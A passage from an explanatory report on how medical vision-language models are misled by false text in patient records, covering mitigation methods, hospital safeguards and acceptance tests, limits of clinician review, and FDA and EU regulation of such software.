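while it received a misleading sentence. They then suppressed heads one at a time and recorded how far δ fell and how much accuracy the model lost on questions without misleading text. They selected the heads with a large effect on δ and a small effect on accuracy, fewer than 1% of the total.

One study used public question sets to locate attention heads in two small models, Hulu-Med-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. When the text and image conflicted, suppressing one group of heads reduced how often models followed the text by up to 41 percentage points, with little loss of accuracy on questions without a conflict. Suppressing a different group, in later layers, made models more likely to answer "unknown" when the image was degraded.

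This is more encouraging than the failed attempts by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues to steer MedGemma-27B. It is also compatible with the small effect of blocking the report in any single layer of that model, because the heads Zhu and colleagues found in Hulu-Med-4B are spread over about ten layers.

But heads that carry false text to the answer probably also carry true text, and accuracy on conflict-free questions does not measure how much a model still gains from a helpful history. For example, the researchers count "no cough reported" as misleading text when the X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, although a doctor would rightly consider it when making that diagnosis.

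### Training the model to use the image

Developers can also train a model to use the image. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) builds on a method that shows a model pairs of reports and trains it to prefer the better one. Its version, DPO-Clin, also shows the same two reports with a second X-ray, for which the other report is better. A model that judged only the wording would choose the wrong report for one of the X-rays, so it has to use the image.

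VALOR, the method in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025), rewards a model first for precise clinical terms and then for reports that match the X-ray. A separate image-text model scores the match. The reward is only as reliable as that model, and such models may be unreliable. BiomedCLIP, for example, did little better than chance at telling matched from mismatched reports in tests by Eldagla and colleagues.

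Both methods aim to reduce factual errors in generated reports, but a model could improve at this without getting better at resisting a false record. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) comes closer to measuring image use directly. It trains models with similar-looking but wrong images, then compares their accuracy when given the real image, a blank one, one with shuffled pixels, a similar image from another case, or no image. The comparison separates the accuracy that depends on the image from the accuracy a model can reach through the text.

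Training has produced some of the largest improvements against misleading text, but it can make correct text less useful. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, retraining raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text by 42.6 percentage points and lowered its accuracy with correct text by 4.7 points. By the same break-even calculation as for GPT-5.5, retraining improves overall accuracy only if more than about 10% of the texts are false (4.7 / (4.7 + 42.6)). If 2% were false, the retrained model would make more mistakes overall than the original, although it would be much safer when the text was wrong.

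## Safeguards in hospitals and in regulation

Whether a hospital should retrain a model, warn it or withhold text depends on how often the record is wrong, which varies between hospitals. A hospital that installs a VLM therefore needs to test the model on its own records and decide which text the model receives.

### Controlling what reaches the model

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an in-house assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, built on Qwen3-235B. The assistant handles only text, but it has several of the controls that an image-reading model would need. When a doctor opens it, the record system gives it access only to the selected patient's data, and only to what that doctor may see. The software collects the signed documents from the patient's file, leaves out letters addressed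 to the patient and documents with little information, and adds up to 20 of the rest to the prompt, stopping at 50,000 characters. From the regional health network, it takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultations and imaging reports.

The restriction to signed documents would also matter when models interpret images, because it would exclude unsigned drafts. In the MC-CXR test, these drafts misled models more than any other text when they were wrong and helped them most when they were correct. The restriction would not exclude all misleading text, since a doctor can sign a note that contains an outdated sentence copied from last week's note.

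The Brussels software also gives the model the date of each document, diagnosis and prescription, so that the model can treat old information with caution. That may not be enough, because MedGemma-27B hardly changed its behaviour when the prompt stated that a report described an earlier scan. Ordinary software can apply a date rule more reliably, for example by leaving out reports older than a set limit when the question is what the current image shows. The limit has to depend on the question, because a radiologist who wants to know whether a lung nodule has grown needs the report from two years ago.

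Limiting the software to one patient's chart stops it from opening the wrong chart, but staff may have filed another patient's report in that chart. Software can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the name, date of birth and examination number in the image file with those on the report. This check will miss a note that has the right name at the top and another patient's findings below.

A hospital can also send the model different record fields for different questions. For a question about what is visible in the image, it could send the location of the pain and leave out unverified provenance fields. It could send much more of the history when the question is about the diagnosis.

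The Brussels assistant follows each answer with a list of the documents it consulted, with links to the originals. Doctors can use the links to check a quotation, but the list doesn't show which document changed the answer, and few doctors will read all 20. To find that document, the software would have to rerun the case repeatedly, leaving out a different document each time.

### An acceptance test

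Before installing a model, a hospital can run paired tests on past cases. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how one might work.

1. Two radiologists read 400 old chest X-rays without the record and agree on whether each one shows a pleural effusion. Half of them do.
2. The model answers from the image alone, then with the patient's real record. A second run with the same record measures random variation.
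3. A radiologist changes one statement in each record so that it contradicts the image. The changes imitate errors that the hospital has found in its own files, such as a report of fluid that doctors have since drained.
4. The model answers again with the altered record.

Suppose the model is right in 320 cases with the real record, and the altered record makes 20 of those answers wrong. The harmful flip rate is 20/320, or 6.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 9.5%. If the hospital requires the upper end of the interval to be below 10%, the model passes, as it would with up to 21 flips.

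A smaller test would often reject a good model. With only 80 initially correct cases, the same rule allows 2 flips. A model with a true flip rate of 5% would pass about 23% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time with 320 cases.

The overall rate can hide a higher, more dangerous rate of missed effusions. If 160 of the 320 correct answers concerned X-rays with an effusion, and 15 of the 20 flips were among them, the altered record made the model miss 9.4% of those effusions. The interval for that group is 5.8% to 14.9%, so the model would fail if the hospital applied the threshold to each group separately.

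The test should also check whether the real record improves accuracy. Suppose the model was right in 292 cases from the image alone, and adding the real record corrected 48 wrong answers but made 20 right answers wrong. Accuracy would rise by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 11). If accuracy did not rise, the hospital could avoid the risk by leaving the record out for this question.

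The threshold should depend on the consequences of a wrong answer. If 2% of records contained such an error, a model with these results would change about one answer in 1,000 from right to wrong. That rate might be acceptable for a small effusion but not for a collapsed lung. Even a 10% limit would be hard to meet, given how often earlier reports misled the models in MC-CXR.

Hospitals should test the whole installed system, because errors can arise outside the model. In the Brussels pilot, a doctor complained that the assistant had left out pathology results, and the cause was how the software indexed them. The altered records used for testing must stay in a separate environment, or they could end up in a real patient's chart.

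### Logs and updates

To reconstruct an error, staff need the exact text and image the model received, the model version, its answer and the report the doctor signed. If the hospital later discovers a misfiled document, it can use these records to find every answer produced with that document in the prompt and run those cases again.

Privacy rules make this harder. Griot and colleagues state that their assistant stores no patient data outside the running session, although the hospital's audit log records who accessed what. To protect patients' anonymity, they sorted the pilot conversations by purpose using only the title and first message, not the replies. A full log would duplicate sensitive parts of the chart, so it would need the same access restrictions as the chart and a deletion date.

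Before the Brussels hospital updates or fine-tunes a model, staff test it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on their own tasks. Selected doctors then use it with real cases for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback. This procedure is sensible for a text assistant, but a VLM could keep its score on written exam questions while becoming easier to mislead about an X-ray. A hospital that uses a VLM should therefore also repeat the acceptance test.

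The same applies when the record system changes. A new report template or a different rule for selecting documents alters the model's input even if the model stays the same. With a commercial API model, the hospital could also run a small, fixed set of cases every week to detect unannounced changes to the model.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device when it first applies to the agency. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, so the notice period in the hospital's contract should cover them too.

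### When doctors stop giving feedback

Hospitals often ask users to report errors, but the Brussels deployment suggests that few will. Doctors in the one-month pilot rated 47 of 815 replies, or 5.8%. After the hospital opened the assistant to all staff, users sent 20,225 messages in five months but gave only 190 ratings, or about 0.9%. Griot and colleagues think the pilot rate was higher partly because the participants were volunteers who knew researchers were observing them. They also point out that busy doctors have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough.

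The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. One doctor gave a reply a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an eye operation, confusing which muscles the surgeon had moved and shortened. The pilot produced no feedback on its 73 conversations about note writing, the use most similar to drafting a radiology report.

A doctor must also notice an error before complaining about it. If a VLM repeats a false statement from an old report, its answer agrees with the chart and may look especially trustworthy, so voluntary reporting is likely to miss errors caused by misleading records.

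Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. If reviewers checked 200 random replies in a month and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1.5%. But errors caused by the record may be rarer than that. Reviewers would probably find more of them by focusing on cases where the model gives a different answer without the record.

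### Does human review catch the errors?

Manufacturers and regulators rely heavily on a doctor to check the model's output. That check is weaker if the doctor has read the same misleading note as the model, because both may then make the same mistake.

Suppose 5% of records are misleading. With a misleading record, the model is wrong 60% of the time and a doctor working alone 30% of the time. With any other record, each is wrong 5% of the time. Overall, the model is wrong in 7.75% of cases and the doctor in 6.25%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.0775 × 0.0625 = 0.5% of cases. The actual figure is

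0.05 × 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.1%,

more than twice as high, because their errors cluster in the same records. This calculation assumes that the doctor forms an opinion without seeing the model's answer.

*Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a study by Nadkarni and Omar from Mount Sinai in New York, compared how easily one detail sways clinicians and language models. They wrote short patient descriptions, each with four possible diagnoses, and added a detail that pointed towards a less likely one. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days, and the expected answer is an ordinary respiratory infection. The added detail is that he returned from Nigeria a week ago, which suggests malaria. The 47 participants, who included medical students, each answered 12 questions with such a detail and 12 without.

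| Group | Chose the suggested diagnosis: without / with the detail | Correct: without / with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 2.0% / 27.8% | 86.3% / 54.6% |
| All 22 language models | 1.4% / 84.9% | 90.9% / 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% / 59.4% | 99.1% / 39.0% |

The detail increased how often the models chose the suggested diagnosis by 57.6 percentage points more than it did for the clinicians (95% confidence interval 50.2 to 65.2). But it also swayed the clinicians substantially, and leaving out the students raised their accuracy with the detail only to 59.8%. Their confidence was not a clear warning of error, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they chose the suggested diagnosis and 3.9 when they were right.

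Some of these "errors" are debatable, because the added details were part of the case and often medically relevant. A doctor who suspects malaria after a trip to Nigeria may be acting sensibly, since missing it could be fatal. Nadkarni and Omar revised or removed cases in which the detail made the suggested diagnosis the most likely one, but physicians on the study team made that judgment. The researchers cite the clinicians' 86.3% accuracy as outside support for their answers. The clinicians achieved that accuracy on the versions without the detail, so it does not confirm that the same answers are right when the detail is included.

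The participants also answered quickly, with median times of 7 to 14 seconds, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. Across the full set of 100 cases, an instruction to prioritize common causes and treat vivid details with caution raised the three strongest models' accuracy when the vivid detail was present from 44.7% to 68.5%. The test cannot show how much harm this instruction would do when a vivid detail really is decisive.

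The clinicians in that study never saw an AI answer, which could have helped them or misled them further. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall transcript, describes the risk of being misled as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Doctors may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system did not prompt them. FDA staff add that the bias grows in urgent situations, when there is less time to consider other information.

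*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on real use in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians received text-based advice from a language model. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 patient visits found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians had kept out fewer than half. The benefits were of a similar size, with 118 visits in which the final notes no longer contained a risk present in the clinician's first version.

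Neither study had radiologists check a VLM's draft against an image, a task in which the reviewer can see the evidence. A hospital could measure how often its radiologists catch errors in such drafts by planting errors in some of the drafts they review in a test environment. The test would need many errors to give a precise estimate. If radiologists caught 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from 58% to 92%.

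Radiologists could also look at the image before they read the draft or the old reports. This would make their opinion more independent, but they would have to search the image without knowing the patient's history. The extra step would also use up some of the time that drafting software is supposed to save.

### What the FDA regulates

In the United States, software that analyses a medical image for a medical purpose is a medical device, while some software that works only with text is not. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains the boundary. Software falls outside the device rules only if it meets four criteria, which come from a 2016 law:

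1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't mainly rely on them.

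A VLM that reads an X-ray for diagnosis fails the first criterion, no matter how much text it also receives. The table shows how the guidance applies to software that a radiology department might use.

| Software | Position |
|---|---|
| Reads an X-ray and drafts findings from it | Device |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests one diagnosis, for a professional to finalise | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one suggestion is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
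| Lists possible next steps based on a written report | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals | Device |

Two programs that work on the same patient can fall in different rows, one in the first and the other in the second. An error in the lightly regulated program's summary can then reach the regulated VLM through the record, and checking each product separately may not reveal this problem.

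The guidance recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, software show professionals any missing, corrupted or unexpected input. Showing this would be useful for VLMs too, but the recommendation is for software that seeks to stay outside the device rules. It also covers only problems the software can detect, and the software may not detect that a fluent report is about the wrong patient. The guidance is not legally binding.

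The FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices built on generative AI, including VLMs that write reports. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers.

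The FDA's framework proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports this approach but wants it refined. Report-drafting software seems fairly low-risk by the measure of independence because a radiologist signs every report. But if radiologists let through many of its errors, the software acts more independently in practice than its description suggests.

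### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis. The regulation classifies devices by risk, and an independent body must check most diagnostic software before it is sold. Under Article 5(5), hospitals can instead make and use their own devices if they meet requirements for safety, performance and quality management.

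The Brussels hospital used this route for its assistant. It notified the Belgian medicines agency and assessed the software as corresponding to class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes. The assistant does not read images, and some of its functions might not count as a device in the United States. A European hospital that sets up a downloaded open-weight VLM to read scans would also take on duties that a manufacturer normally has.

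The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent check. The industry had asked for a single set of rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to exempt some industrial AI but not medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing also concludes that medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and the device rules.

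The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As of December 2026, manufacturers therefore have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation but not yet with these duties.

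Products already in use before August 2028 will have to meet these requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date. A hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged VLM from early 2028 that never had to meet them. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The European Commission can also drop individual AI Act requirements for a type of product if the device rules already give equivalent protection.

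### No required test with altered records

Neither the FDA's decision support guidance nor the AI Act appears to require manufacturers to test a model with altered records. The closest provisions are two general ones in the AI Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. A false report in a patient's file could well count as such an error, but the article doesn't prescribe a paired test or a maximum harmful flip rate. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design their systems so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't specify how many errors those people must catch.

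A manufacturer can report high accuracy on correctly filed records without showing how its model performs when a record is wrong. Before buying, hospitals can ask for results on wrong records, with separate figures for draft notes, earlier reports and reasons for the scan, because these misled models to very different degrees.
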